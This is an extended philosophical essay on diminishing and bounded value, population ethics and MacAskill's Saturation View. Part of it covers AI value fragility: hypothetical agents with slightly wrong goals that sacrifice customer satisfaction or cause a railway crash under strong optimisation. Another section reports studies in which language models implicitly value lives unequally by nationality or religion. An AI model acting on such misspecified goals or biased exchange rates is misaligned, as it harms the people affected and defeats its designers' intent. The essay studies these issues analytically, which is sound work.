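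A planner can check for this problem by asking where the money would go if the budget were ten times larger. If nearly all of the extra money would go to one value, that value is linear or close to linear over the relevant range. The best reply is that the planner can set aside enough for the satiable values before dividing the rest, since they are cheap to protect in a rich world. With a budget of a million, giving x ten times as much would reduce y's share by less than 0.1 per cent.

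### Opposed values

Suppose one group wants as many people as possible to live, and another wants there to be no suffering. Each new colony adds thousands of happy people and a few who will suffer, so the first group welcomes it and the second regrets it. The shape of each group's value curve determines how much that group gains or loses from another colony, but no shape would make both groups welcome it.

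Diminishing value can make a compromise more or less tolerable. Suppose there is room for 100 colonies, which one group wants and another opposes because of the suffering they would contain. If the first group's benefit grows with the square root of the number of colonies, fifty colonies give it 71 per cent of what it wants. If the second group thinks each colony is equally bad, it suffers half of the loss it fears. Fifty colonies are then better for the first group than a coin toss between none and 100, and no worse for the second. But if the second group minds the first cases of suffering most, so that its loss also grows with the square root, it suffers 71 per cent of that loss. Compared with the coin toss, it loses as much from the compromise as the first group gains. If it accepts nothing short of a world without suffering, even one colony causes its full loss.

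Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) uses a similar conflict to show how far like-minded people can diverge. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, while strict negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups have similar habits of thought and even share blogging communities. But Carlsmith expects that, with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while strict negative utilitarians would want it empty.

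Such a conflict can stay hidden while resources are scarce, because both groups may campaign for the same hospitals. As with the dispute over the statue, a planner can detect it by asking what would happen if resources grew. Another sign is that one side would rather see the extra resources destroyed than used for the other side's ends.

The best reply is that people can sometimes remove whatever makes the values conflict. If medicine could prevent suffering in the colonies, both groups might accept them, and any remaining dispute would be about money. In Forethought's example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create a society that is both blissful and wise. But preventing suffering won't satisfy someone who objects to the new lives themselves.

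### Wrong curves and thresholds

A smooth curve can be badly misleading if a good is worthless below some minimum. Suppose a planner has 90 units to protect three endangered species, each of which needs 40 to survive. If the planner assumes logarithmic value, each species will get 30 units and all three will die out. Giving two species 45 units each would have saved both. With a budget of 120, the equal division would have saved all three, and nobody would have noticed the error in the curve.

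Planners often do not know where the threshold is. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 60 units and is independent for each species. With 30 units each, every species has a 25 per cent chance of survival, and there is a 42 per cent chance of losing all three. If the planner gives one species 60 units, another 30 and the third none, the first is certain to survive and the second has a 25 per cent chance. On average, 1.25 species survive under the unequal division and 0.75 under the equal one, so a planner who divides the units equally to be fair to every species may save fewer of them.

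The planner can also include every value and still get the trade-offs between them disastrously wrong. *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, an informal account of work at Dovetail Research, describes an AI agent that buys ingredients for a restaurant. Its designers trained it to value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it values meals enough relative to satisfaction, it will buy the cheapest ingredients, serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

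The accompanying paper, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), proves that in such cases, for any point on the Pareto frontier, some goal rewards more of every attribute and yet has that point as its single best outcome. So even if we know that an agent values all the right things, we can't be sure of an outcome better than the worst point on the frontier.

The theorem assumes that human value is bounded, and it implies that planners should check how bad the worst point on the frontier is. In the earlier example of a council with square-root values, the worst point gives everything to health or everything to art, for a total of 10 points. The best division scores 14.1, so the council loses at most 29 per cent, which is bad but probably not catastrophic. If the worst point would be intolerable, the planner needs to know much more about how the agent trades one value against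 another.

A plan deserves suspicion when it gives several values much less than anyone has tried before, because nobody has observed how quickly value falls at those levels. The best response is to look for minimum amounts before applying the equal-margin rule, and to be willing to give up one good completely if the budget cannot keep all of them above their minimums. For a good that nobody can restore, such as a species, it also makes sense to give more than the estimated minimum.

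### Is human value fragile?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the much more sweeping claim in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it reliably inherit human values in detail. He argued that losing a single value can be enough: "A single blow and all value shatters." He thought this was true of more than one value, but not of every value.

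Three of his examples each describe a mind that lacks one part of human value. A mind without boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that values the right feelings, but does not care whether they are about anything real, might feel that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A mind that values discoveries but not conscious experience might fill the universe with discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy.

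Boredom is closely related to diminishing value, because a mind without it would value each repetition of an experience as much as the first, while people value each repetition less. Yudkowsky expected some readers to reply that any intelligent mind would develop boredom because exploring is useful. He answered that such a mind would explore only as much as its goal required and then repeat the best option it had found. In his view, humans want novelty for its own sake because of our particular evolutionary history.

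These are convincing examples of great loss, but how much is lost by omitting one value depends on whether values add up or multiply. If a good future has ten equally important satiable values, omitting one loses about 10 per cent of the total if their contributions add up, and all of it if they multiply. Multiplication seems to fit a world of discoveries without consciousness, since most people would not consider it nine tenths as good as a future that also had consciousness, while a world without comedy seems closer to addition.

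Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, suggest that the value of the future may be a product of many factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. One version of their model has five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the expected value of their product is only about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others has a value of only 0.034. If four factors are at 0.9 and the fifth is at 0.05, their average is 0.73 but their product is only 0.03. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this with a person whose life goes well in every way except for severe depression.

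Carlsmith looked for a general argument behind Yudkowsky's examples. The closest he found is extremal Goodhart, a version of Goodhart's law that applies to extreme cases. A slightly wrong goal may agree well with the right one among the options people normally consider, but the two may be unrelated across the far larger set of options that a powerful optimiser searches. The option that scores best on the wrong goal might then be no better by the right goal than one picked at random.

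He does not think this argument is conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the two goals diverge. He also cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific kinds of small difference. A goal that leaves out consciousness lacks something most other values depend on, so we can infer little from it about a goal that gives friendship slightly too much weight.

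Carlsmith's main worry is that the argument applies to people too. Some of his friends would be happy with endless repetition of the best experience, or with a life inside an experience machine. By Yudkowsky's standard, the futures they want would be almost worthless. Two classical utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect happiness might also find each other's ideal universe worthless. Carlsmith thinks many people would create a much better future than a machine that only makes paperclips. If so, some small differences in values do not destroy all value, even under strong optimisation, and we need a further reason to think that small errors in an AI's values would.

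He also raises the possibility that people's selfish desires will "saturate" as they become rich, so that their more impartial values dominate. He calls this a convenient empirical assumption, and asks whether people could give an AI values that saturate too. The earlier examples suggest that this would only partly help. An AI whose values saturate would have less reason to use every available resource, but it could still neglect a value its designers left out.

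The Dovetail research describes more exactly how small an error can be catastrophic. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. The agent agrees about the first three but gives the crash a value of 1. It is wrong about only one setting in four, yet the more power it has to optimise, the more certain the crash becomes.

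*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* proves that when a world's states vary continuously, no test of this kind can rule out catastrophe, however small an error it allows. A value function can match people's values almost everywhere and still have a narrow spike at the worst possible state. Satiable values help somewhat when the number of states is finite. The more states people consider perfect, the more disagreement designers can allow without accepting a fully catastrophic goal.

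These theorems prove that catastrophic goals exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?* acknowledges that the spike is an unnatural construction. Estimating its probability by assuming that simpler goals are more likely can give almost any answer, depending on how one measures simplicity. The theorems are good evidence against any claim that safety is guaranteed, but much weaker evidence that a slightly wrong goal will usually lead to disaster.

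### Do bounded values make a great future easy?

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even if people's values are satiable, a rich and peaceful future may not be nearly as good as possible. They call a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best future that humanity could realistically achieve. They measure value using gambles, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. If a guaranteed future is worth less than half of the best one, a gamble with equal chances of the best future and extinction is better than the guarantee.

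Their test case is a future they call common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people live in our solar system at any time, all of them happy and free, and almost nobody suffers. If value is linear in resources, this future achieves almost none of the value that is possible. Even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the value of the best future, because humanity could affect roughly 20 billion galaxies. Reaching the best future would also require putting resources to their most valuable uses, which may be far better than nearly all the others.

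This conclusion can still hold if the curve is bounded. If the bound applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe already contains a vast number of other civilisations, humanity can move only a tiny distance along the curve. Any smooth curve is almost straight over such a short distance. With a million units already present on a logarithmic curve, for example, the thousandth extra unit adds only 0.1 per cent less than the first. So someone who believes that value is bounded may still have to act as if it were linear.

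The alternative is to put the bound on the difference that humanity makes. A civilisation might then get close to the ceiling, but the result depends on how we count bad things. Suppose one option produces 10 units of good and 1 unit of bad, and another produces 5 units of good and no bad. Let the curve be 1 − exp(−x/2), with goods and bads weighted equally. If we subtract the bad first and then apply the curve, the first option scores 0.99 and the second 0.92. If we apply the curve to goods and bads separately and then subtract, the first option scores 0.60 and the second still scores 0.92.

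Counting bads separately from goods makes even a small proportion of them disastrous in a very large future. Suppose common-sense utopia around one star reaches half of the ceiling on good. If bads follow the same curve, one star system's worth of bads reaches half of the limit on bad. A civilisation that spread to every star we could reach would therefore fall short of being mostly great if it contained just one star system's worth of bads. The loss is so large because the first units of bad matter most, much as a planner who forgets a value loses the units of it that matter most.

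Subtracting first avoids this problem but creates another. A future with a million galaxies of goods, a million galaxies of equally weighty bads, and one common-sense utopia would count as mostly great, because the goods and bads in the galaxies cancel out. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that implausible, and most people would probably agree. They conclude that few plausible views make a mostly great future easy to reach.

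Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument is a strong objection to the idea that satiable values guarantee a nearly ideal future. As they accept, it is a much weaker argument for expecting catastrophe, because a future can be far less than half as good as the best one and still be wonderful. The exception is when bads count separately and outweigh everything else, because a future can then be worse than extinction.

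People who are unsure which view is right need to put the views on one scale, and the choice of scale matters as much here as it did for the council. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best future on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views. If extinction is set at 0 and the best future at 1 on every view, common-sense utopia averages about 0.53, which looks fairly good. But when astronomers discovered in the early twentieth century that the universe was vastly bigger than they had thought, anyone using this scale would have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight in ordinary choices. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this absurd and prefer methods that give the unbounded view more influence.

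### Trade between satiable and insatiable values

Forethought's essay gives a more hopeful reason to care about the difference between satiable and linear values. Suppose most people would be nearly satisfied with common-sense utopia, and a minority are total utilitarians who want as much well-being as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave all the other galaxies to the minority. Both groups would get almost everything they want, even though the majority would have only about one galaxy in 20 billion. This is the same as the planner's division between x and y, except that the people who care about x now agree to it.

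Trade can also help when groups want different things from the same resources. One group may care about planets near our star while another is happy with distant galaxies, or some people may want benefits soon while others are willing to wait. The essay compares such a trade to a millionaire buying nearly every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait from owners who prefer the money.

Two groups with linear values usually have less to gain from trading with each other. If each wants every galaxy used for its own purpose, and the purposes have nothing in common, each does about as well by keeping what it has. Similar values don't necessarily make trade easier. Two people who each want the world devoted to worshipping their own god may find it harder to reach a bargain with each other than with an environmentalist.

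Threats could make bargaining worse than no contact. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. He loses whether he gives in or refuses. If bads count separately from goods or weigh more than they do, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the value of the future. Forethought considers this problem serious and under-studied, and is not confident that groups with different values could agree on a legal system that reliably prevented such threats.

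Trade also works only if people with the right values have something to trade. A dictator who controls everything does not need to bargain, and a majority may ban something that it barely cares about but a minority values greatly. For reasons like these, the essay is only moderately optimistic. MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1 per cent of its possible value. He raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent because of the arguments about agreement and trade.

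The timing of a bargain can matter too. People whose preferences follow ln x + 0.01y care mainly about getting more x when they have 50 units each, and another group could satisfy much of what they want by giving them a little more. Once they own a million units, they already have all the x they would choose, and every further unit goes to y. The other group may then have to give up far more to reach a settlement than it would have while they were poor.

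## Whether additional lives have diminishing value

The hypothetical city council valued every life equally. People often respond to large numbers of victims as if each additional life were worth much less than the one before, and language models' choices follow a similar pattern. Most of this seems to be a mistake in reasoning about numbers. But some philosophers have argued that additional lives really can add less value to the world, and the latest such theory applies the discount only to lives or experiences that closely resemble others.

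### How people respond to numbers of victims

Migrating birds die when they land in ponds of waste oil that they mistake for water. Desvousges and colleagues (1993), in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, asked people how much they would pay for nets to cover the ponds. Each person read only one figure for how many birds the nets would save. On average, people offered 80 dollars to save 2,000 birds, 78 dollars to save 20,000 and 88 dollars to save 200,000. Even if offers had grown only logarithmically, starting from zero for one bird, they would have risen from 80 dollars for 2,000 birds to about 128 dollars for 200,000.

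The respondents may have had a reason for this, since the survey also described the birds as a share of the whole population, and even the largest number was only about 2 per cent. Someone who cares mainly about whether the population survives has little reason to pay more for 2 per cent than for a fraction of 1 per cent. Exxon, which faced large claims after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, paid for the research and stood to gain if such surveys looked unreliable. *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997) lists more than thirty surveys in which people did offer more for a larger good, though not necessarily proportionately more.

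In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic, Johnson and colleagues found that people were more willing to send aid that would save 4,500 lives to a Rwandan refugee camp of 11,000 people than to one of 250,000. In another experiment, people decided how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk, which is about $1,111 per life in the smaller group and $100 in the larger one.

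Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists behind that work, drew the results together in *If I Look at the Mass I Will Never Act* (2007), an essay on why people fail to respond to genocide. He considered two curves for how concern changes with the number of victims. On one, concern keeps rising, but more and more slowly. On the other, it eventually falls, so that people care less about many victims than about one. His evidence for the falling curve included an experiment in which people gave more to help one sick child than a group of eight, although the total sum needed was the same. In another experiment, by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, people gave an average of $2.38 out of $5 after reading about a hungry girl in Mali, and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people.

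The evidence for the falling curve is weaker than the evidence for the flat one. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the experiment about the Malian girl with a much larger sample and found no difference between the two appeals. They suggested that people were insensitive to the number of victims. However, the donations in their study were hypothetical, while those in the original experiment were real, so the original finding may still hold when people give real money.

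### A value or a mistake?

As in the earlier flood example, the thousandth victim has as much to lose as the first. Who counts as the thousandth is also arbitrary. If rescuers could save a thousand people at once, the only order among them would be one that someone assigned.

Flat responses also make people's choices depend on how the victims are grouped. At 80 dollars for each 2,000 birds, a hundred separate appeals would raise 8,000 dollars per person, but a single appeal for the same 200,000 birds raised 88 dollars. Few households could afford to keep giving, so the real total would be lower. Still, the value of the birds should not depend on how a charity divides its appeals.

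The best defence of flat responses is that people care about something besides the number of lives saved. Saving 4,500 people out of 11,000 might keep a community together, while saving 4,500 out of 250,000 might not. A donor may also have a fixed amount to give and want only to know that the cause is a good one. When many people are at risk, another project might save more of them for the same money, which would be a reason to expect more from the institute.

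These reasons could justify a modest difference, but hardly one as large as in the grant experiment. A person who followed both median answers would fund an institute that saved 9,000 lives and turn down one that saved 90,000 at the same cost. Few people would defend that choice after seeing the two cases side by side. The most likely explanation is that participants judged the numbers by ratio.

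### Language models' choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues measured how language models trade lives against each other. They gave a model two outcomes, such as different numbers of people from two countries being saved, and made it answer "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders and usually ten times. They then assigned each outcome a utility so that the gap between two utilities would predict how often the model picked one outcome over the other.

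"Utility Engineering" fitted the curve U(N) = a·ln N + b to the utilities for each group of people, where N is the number of lives, b is the utility of one life, and a determines how much utility rises each time N doubles. It dropped any group whose utilities did not fit the curve well. By this method, GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist's. The model also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both well above lives in the United States.

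Exchange rates like these can depend on the number of lives involved. If a is the same for two groups, the exchange rate between them is constant. But if a is 1 for the first group and 0.5 for the second, and b is 0 for both, the rate changes with the number of lives. One life then counts the same in either group, but 10 lives from the first group match 100 from the second, and 100 from the first match 10,000 from the second.

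A flat curve can also turn a slight preference into an extreme rate. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gives fitted utilities for newer models, and in one case saving two humans scored 2.27 and saving sixty scored 2.91. If the curve between them is logarithmic, a is about 0.19. With an a that small, a gap of only 0.43 between two groups would imply an exchange rate of about ten to one. (The zero point of these utilities is arbitrary, so the scores don't mean that saving sixty people is only 28 per cent better than saving two.)

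It is also unclear whether the logarithm describes how much the model values the lives or how easily it tells the numbers apart. The utilities are estimated from how consistently the model chooses, so a model that valued every life equally but compared large numbers imprecisely could produce the same curve. Choices between gambles would help settle this. A model whose utility was logarithmic would rather save 100 people for certain than take an even chance of saving 10 or 900, although the gamble saves 455 on average. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities for gambles were close to the average utility of the possible outcomes. If that is also true of gambles with lives, the curve would affect the model's choices when outcomes are uncertain.

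*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) objects that forced choices may create the preferences they seem to reveal. In its experiment, GPT-4o compared lives in the same eleven countries. It chose the neutral midpoint every time the scale had one, but its answers produced a ranking of countries when the scale had none.

The missing midpoint cannot be the whole explanation. Mazeika and colleagues had argued that a model with no preference tends to pick the same letter in either order, so averaging the two orders produces a tie. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. A preference that remains after this averaging is probably more than a habit of picking one letter. But a slight leaning in forced choices, from a model that calls all lives equal when allowed to, is weak evidence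 that it values an American life at a tenth of a Japanese life.

The wording of the questions is another weakness. The prompt asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, which is close to asking which piece of news is better. News that doctors had saved a thousand people from cholera in a rich country would also mean that cholera had broken out there. A model could reasonably prefer the same news from a country where cholera is common without valuing that country's people more.

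Newer models' rates also shift with the task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The models' overall rankings of fifty outcomes hardly changed, but the ratio of two outcomes' utilities typically differed between settings by a factor of about 2.5, and by 3.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When writing a school essay, Claude ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions, but for none of them when it had no task.

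Those questions involved single deaths or single years of life, so they don't show how value changes with the number of people saved. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* doesn't show this either. It covers 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, but its questions are about whose influence the models would welcome and whom they trust, not how many people they would save. Language models learn from human writing, so a flat curve in their choices would be weak evidence that additional lives really matter less.

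### Variable-value theories

The philosophical case that additional lives really do have diminishing value starts from a problem with adding up well-being. A large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would have more total well-being than a billion people with excellent lives. Parfit called the claim that the larger population is better the Repugnant Conclusion.

Thomas Hurka proposed a solution in *Value and Population Size* (1983), and Yew-Kwang Ng examined a similar one in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?* (1989). On these theories, extra people add a lot of value to a small population and very little to a large one. In a simple version, the value of a population is its average well-being multiplied by a concave, bounded function of its size. Suppose the function is n/(n + 1), where n is the number of people in billions. One billion people with a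 well-being of 100 then have a total value of 50, while any number of people with a well-being of 1 have a total value of less than 1.

However, this kind of theory implies that adding happy people can make the world worse. Ninety-nine billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a value of 99. If another hundred billion people join them at 50, average welfare and the population's value both fall to about 75, although the newcomers have good lives and nobody else is worse off. Ng himself rejected this kind of theory and accepted the Repugnant Conclusion. The simple version also assigns the same value to a billion different people and a billion copies of one person, if they are equally well off.

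### The Saturation View

In *The Saturation View* (2026), a Forethought draft, MacAskill sets out a theory he is developing with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. The draft begins with two imagined worlds of equal size. In one, people lead very good lives and differ greatly in their bodies, characters, interests and achievements. In the other, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in the varied world. MacAskill thinks the varied world is better.

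Most theories of population ethics imply the opposite, because they accept two principles. One is that a world improves if some people become better off and nobody becomes worse off. The other is that two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of well-being. By the first principle, the varied world would improve if everyone in it rose to the level of its best-off member. It would then have the same number of people at each level as the world of copies, so by the second principle the two would be equally good. The world of copies is therefore better than the original varied world.

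MacAskill considers whether people like variety only because it helps them learn or lets them hedge against uncertainty about what is valuable. He thinks these explanations are incomplete. Offered an immensely long life, most people would probably not choose to relive their single best moment forever, even if they could never get bored. He argues that if variety matters within a life, it should also matter across lives. He adds that Michelangelo's original *David* was worth more than any replica. The argument about lives is stronger than the one about statues, because a replica of a statue has no life that can go well or badly. But it will persuade only people who think the boundaries between persons have little moral importance, a view that many utilitarians hold but many of their critics don't share.

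The theory arranges all possible types of experience in a space, with similar types close together. Each experience adds its well-being to its own point in the space and to nearby points. At every point, a concave, bounded function converts the accumulated well-being into value. Suffering accumulates separately in the same way, and the theory subtracts it at the end:

V = ∫ C(s)·φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s)·φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s)

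Here, s is a point in the space, and I⁺ and I⁻ are the amounts of well-being and suffering accumulated there. The function φ rises from 0 towards 1 at a decreasing rate, C is the most a point can contribute, and μ measures the size of each region.

MacAskill illustrates this with a three-by-three grid of squares. The eight outer squares represent types of experience that can be very good or very bad, and the middle square represents a type that is never more than barely good or barely bad. An outer type divides its well-being equally among its own square and every square it touches, including diagonally, so a corner type reaches four squares and a type in the middle of a side reaches six. The middle type reaches only its own square. A square that receives x units of well-being is worth x/(x + 1), so it is worth 0.5 with one unit and 0.75 with three, and its value never reaches 1.

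Suppose a world contains 8 units of well-being in a corner type (red), 6 in the type beside it (purple), and 4 units of suffering in another corner type (turquoise).

| Squares | Units reaching each square | Value of each square | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four reached by both red and purple | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Two reached by purple alone | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Four reached by turquoise suffering | 1 | −0.5 | −2 |

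The world is worth 2. If all its well-being were in copies of a single experience, its value could approach 6 but would stay below it, however happy the copies were, because no type reaches more than six squares. A world with every outer type can approach 9. With 600 units of well-being, copies of the purple experience are worth 5.94, while an even spread over the eight outer types is worth 8.85.

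Barely good experiences do even worse because they reach only the middle square. Even 10^100 of them, at 0.001 units each, are together worth slightly less than 1, while 6 units of purple alone are worth 3. In the full theory, each experience reaches only a tiny part of the space, so a population of excellent lives must be large and varied to be better than every possible population of barely good ones.

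This blocks Parfit's argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. The argument starts with a population of people who have excellent lives. In the first step, they all become slightly happier and a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living are added, which seems to be an improvement. In the second step, everyone ends up at the same low level of wellbeing, slightly above the previous average, which seems to be another improvement. MacAskill accepts the first step if it doesn't change what kinds of experience people have. He rejects the second because it eliminates all the kinds of experience that exist only in excellent lives.

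Diminishing value alone would not give this result. If barely good experiences could reach every part of the space, enough of them could fill it as well as excellent ones could. The theory therefore assumes that they can't. MacAskill defends this assumption in two ways. First, the space is meant to represent only the variety worth having, so our judgement that the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant can help determine the shape of the space. But this means that the theory partly assumes what it was meant to explain. Second, some experiences, such as creative insight, have no barely good form. This is more convincing for single experiences than for whole lives, since a life full of joy and agony can also be barely worth living.

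The theory does not support the people who undervalued large groups of refugees. MacAskill suggests that φ should be almost a straight line until there are enormous numbers of near-copies. One function he gives, x/(1 + x^10)^(1/10), differs from a straight line by only about one part in 10,000 when it is halfway to its ceiling. The thousandth survivor of a flood would then count practically as much as the first, even if their experiences were very similar.

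### Objections to the Saturation View

A torture victim suffers no less because others have suffered in the same way. But in the symmetrical version of the theory, the victim's suffering can make the world almost no worse. Suppose the grid already contains 4,000 units of turquoise suffering and nothing good. Another 4,000 units would lower its value by only 0.002, though the first 4 units lowered it by 2. A single barely good experience, worth 0.009 units in the middle square, would raise the grid's value by about 0.009. Adding both this experience and the extra 4,000 units of suffering would therefore be better than adding neither.

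MacAskill calls this the cheap suffering problem and considers the difficulties with very bad worlds the strongest argument against his view. He could limit only the value of good experiences and let the badness of suffering grow in proportion to its amount. But then any chance, however small, of a vast enough amount of suffering would outweigh a near-certain utopia. He adds that other theories with a limit on badness have a similar problem. Suppose someone thinks the universe is equally likely to be empty or already full of suffering. They can do nothing, or take a gamble that creates one barely good life if it is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it is full. A theory with a limit on badness can recommend the gamble, because the extra suffering would hardly lower a value already near its limit.

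This reply shows that other theories have the same problem as his, but it may equally be a reason to reject limits on badness. Raising the limit to an astronomical level, as he suggests, makes such cases very rare but doesn't eliminate them. The problem also seems worse for suffering than for happiness, because it is fairly easy to believe that the trillionth copy of a blissful afternoon adds little to the world, but much harder to believe this about the trillionth copy of an hour of torture.

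Some readers also doubted that varied tortures are worse than the same torture repeated. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill replied that the theory could treat all suffering as one type, so that variety would not affect how bad it was. That answers their point, but an additional victim would still count for less once there was enough suffering of any kind.

Another objection is that diminishing value makes the value of a life depend on remote strangers. In an otherwise empty grid, a purple experience of 6 units adds 3. If people in another galaxy have already had 6,000 units of purple experience, the same experience adds about 0.000006. It seems odd that someone deciding whether to have a child would need to know about distant aliens or the ancient Egyptians.

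MacAskill answers that anyone who values variety has to let the value of a life depend to some extent on other lives, because variety is a relation between lives. His theory limits this dependence to lives that are alike. If two populations have no region of the space of possible experiences in common, their values simply add up, which is almost never true on Ng's formula. MacAskill thinks it would seem natural to prefer creating something new if exact replicas of ancient Egypt had already existed trillions of times. This is a good answer for a world of ordinary size, but it is less reassuring in an infinite universe. As one reader pointed out, every type of experience may already exist infinitely many times in such a universe, and then nothing anyone does could add value.

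The draft has two responses to that case. One is to accept that a completely filled region cannot get any better. The other is to use numbers that allow infinitely small differences, so each further good experience still improves the world by an infinitely small amount. MacAskill leans towards the second. It would give people a reason to prefer helping to not helping, but only a weak justification for providing a hospital.

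The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that moving from a world of copies to a varied one makes some people worse off and benefits nobody. MacAskill agreed, but replied that anyone who thinks nature or art has value apart from its effects on people must accept the same kind of sacrifice. Another commenter worried that the theory would give extra resources to one tycoon if a billion people already led similar middling lives. MacAskill answered that a change in well-being alone does not create a new type of life, and that inequality is never an improvement if variety stays the same. He also prefers to apply the theory to experiences instead of whole lives, because applying it to whole lives would favour helping people with unusual lives over worse-off people with ordinary ones.

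A logarithm would also make each further copy count for less, but φ needs a ceiling as well. Without one, endless copies and the Repugnant Conclusion would both return at larger numbers. If each square of the grid were worth ln(1 + x), for example, the varied world with 600 units of well-being would be worth about 37. About 3,030 units of purple copies would equal it, and so would about 17 billion billion barely good experiences of 0.001 units each.

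A logarithm would also let tiny chances of enormous gains dominate decisions. Suppose one option guarantees an outcome worth 100, and the other offers a one in a billion chance of something better and otherwise nothing. On a logarithmic curve, a large enough population is worth more than 100 billion, so the gamble has a higher expected value than the guarantee if the prize is big enough. If value cannot exceed 1,000, no gamble with less than a one in ten chance of success can beat the guarantee.

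MacAskill's independent reason for a ceiling on value is that the space to fill is limited. Limited space doesn't guarantee a ceiling, because even the nine squares of the grid could hold unlimited value if each were worth the logarithm of what reached it. Each point needs its own ceiling. The support for this is the judgement that no number of copies of one life could be better than some large and varied world. People who share that judgement have to accept that in a nearly full world, even an enormous benefit to one person may not outweigh a slight harm to another.

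## How to choose when two goods have no exchange rate

The equal-margin rule and the normalised scores in earlier sections rely on the assumption that some amount of one good exactly makes up for the loss of another. For the city council, forty extra opening days at the museum were worth one ambulance crew. Some philosophers doubt that such a number always exists. If they are right, there may be no exact rate between crews and museum days, even for a planner who knows every relevant fact about both.

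### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were equally good, any small improvement to the legal career would make it the better one. Yet few people who find the choice hard would find it easy after a small rise in the lawyer's pay.

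Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, compares a lawyer with a philosopher, adds $1,000 to the lawyer's salary, and gives the argument a general form:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good either.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good things must be better than the other. All the comparisons must be in the same respect, such as how good each option is as a career.

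The council can face the same problem. Suppose it is sure that 20 extra opening days would not make up for losing a crew and that 60 would, but at 40 days neither option seems better. Forty-one days are better than 40, yet even with the extra day, neither option seems better than the other. The council has a range of exchange rates rather than an exact one, but it can still reject 20 days and accept 60.

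Chang also gives a version that doesn't rely on anyone's judgement about a particular pair. Suppose one extra day can never turn an offer from worse than a crew into better than a crew. Since 20 days are worse and 60 are better, some offer in between must be neither. If that offer were exactly as good as a crew, half a day more would make it better and half a day less would make it worse. One day would then separate a worse offer from a better one, which contradicts the assumption.

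The argument's weak point is the assumption that one day never makes the difference. The similarly tempting assumption that one hair never makes the difference to whether a man is bald leads to the absurd conclusion that a man with a full head of hair is bald. Chang denies that her argument has this flaw, but much of the later debate is about whether it does.

### Four explanations of a hard choice

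One explanation is that one option is better, or the two are exactly equal, but the chooser doesn't know which is true. Chang replies that someone comparing a cup of coffee with a cup of tea knows how both taste to them, so it is hard to see what hidden fact could make the tea taste better. She also describes an appointments committee that reads two candidates' work, collects outside opinions, argues at length and concludes that neither candidate has shown more talent. She thinks the committee has positive evidence for that conclusion.

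The coffee example is convincing, but few important choices depend only on how something tastes to the chooser. The committee example is weaker, because careful people who cannot detect a small difference may easily conclude that neither candidate is better.

John Broome attributes this to vagueness. "Better than" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, so that it is neither true nor false that 40 opening days are better than a crew. The council could make its standard precise by valuing a crew at any number of days between 20 and 60. If a crew is worth 30 days, both 40 and 41 days are better than the crew, and if it is worth 50, neither is. Adding a day therefore doesn't settle which option is better, although every precise rate ranks them. For this reason, *The small improvement argument* (2008) concludes that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy.

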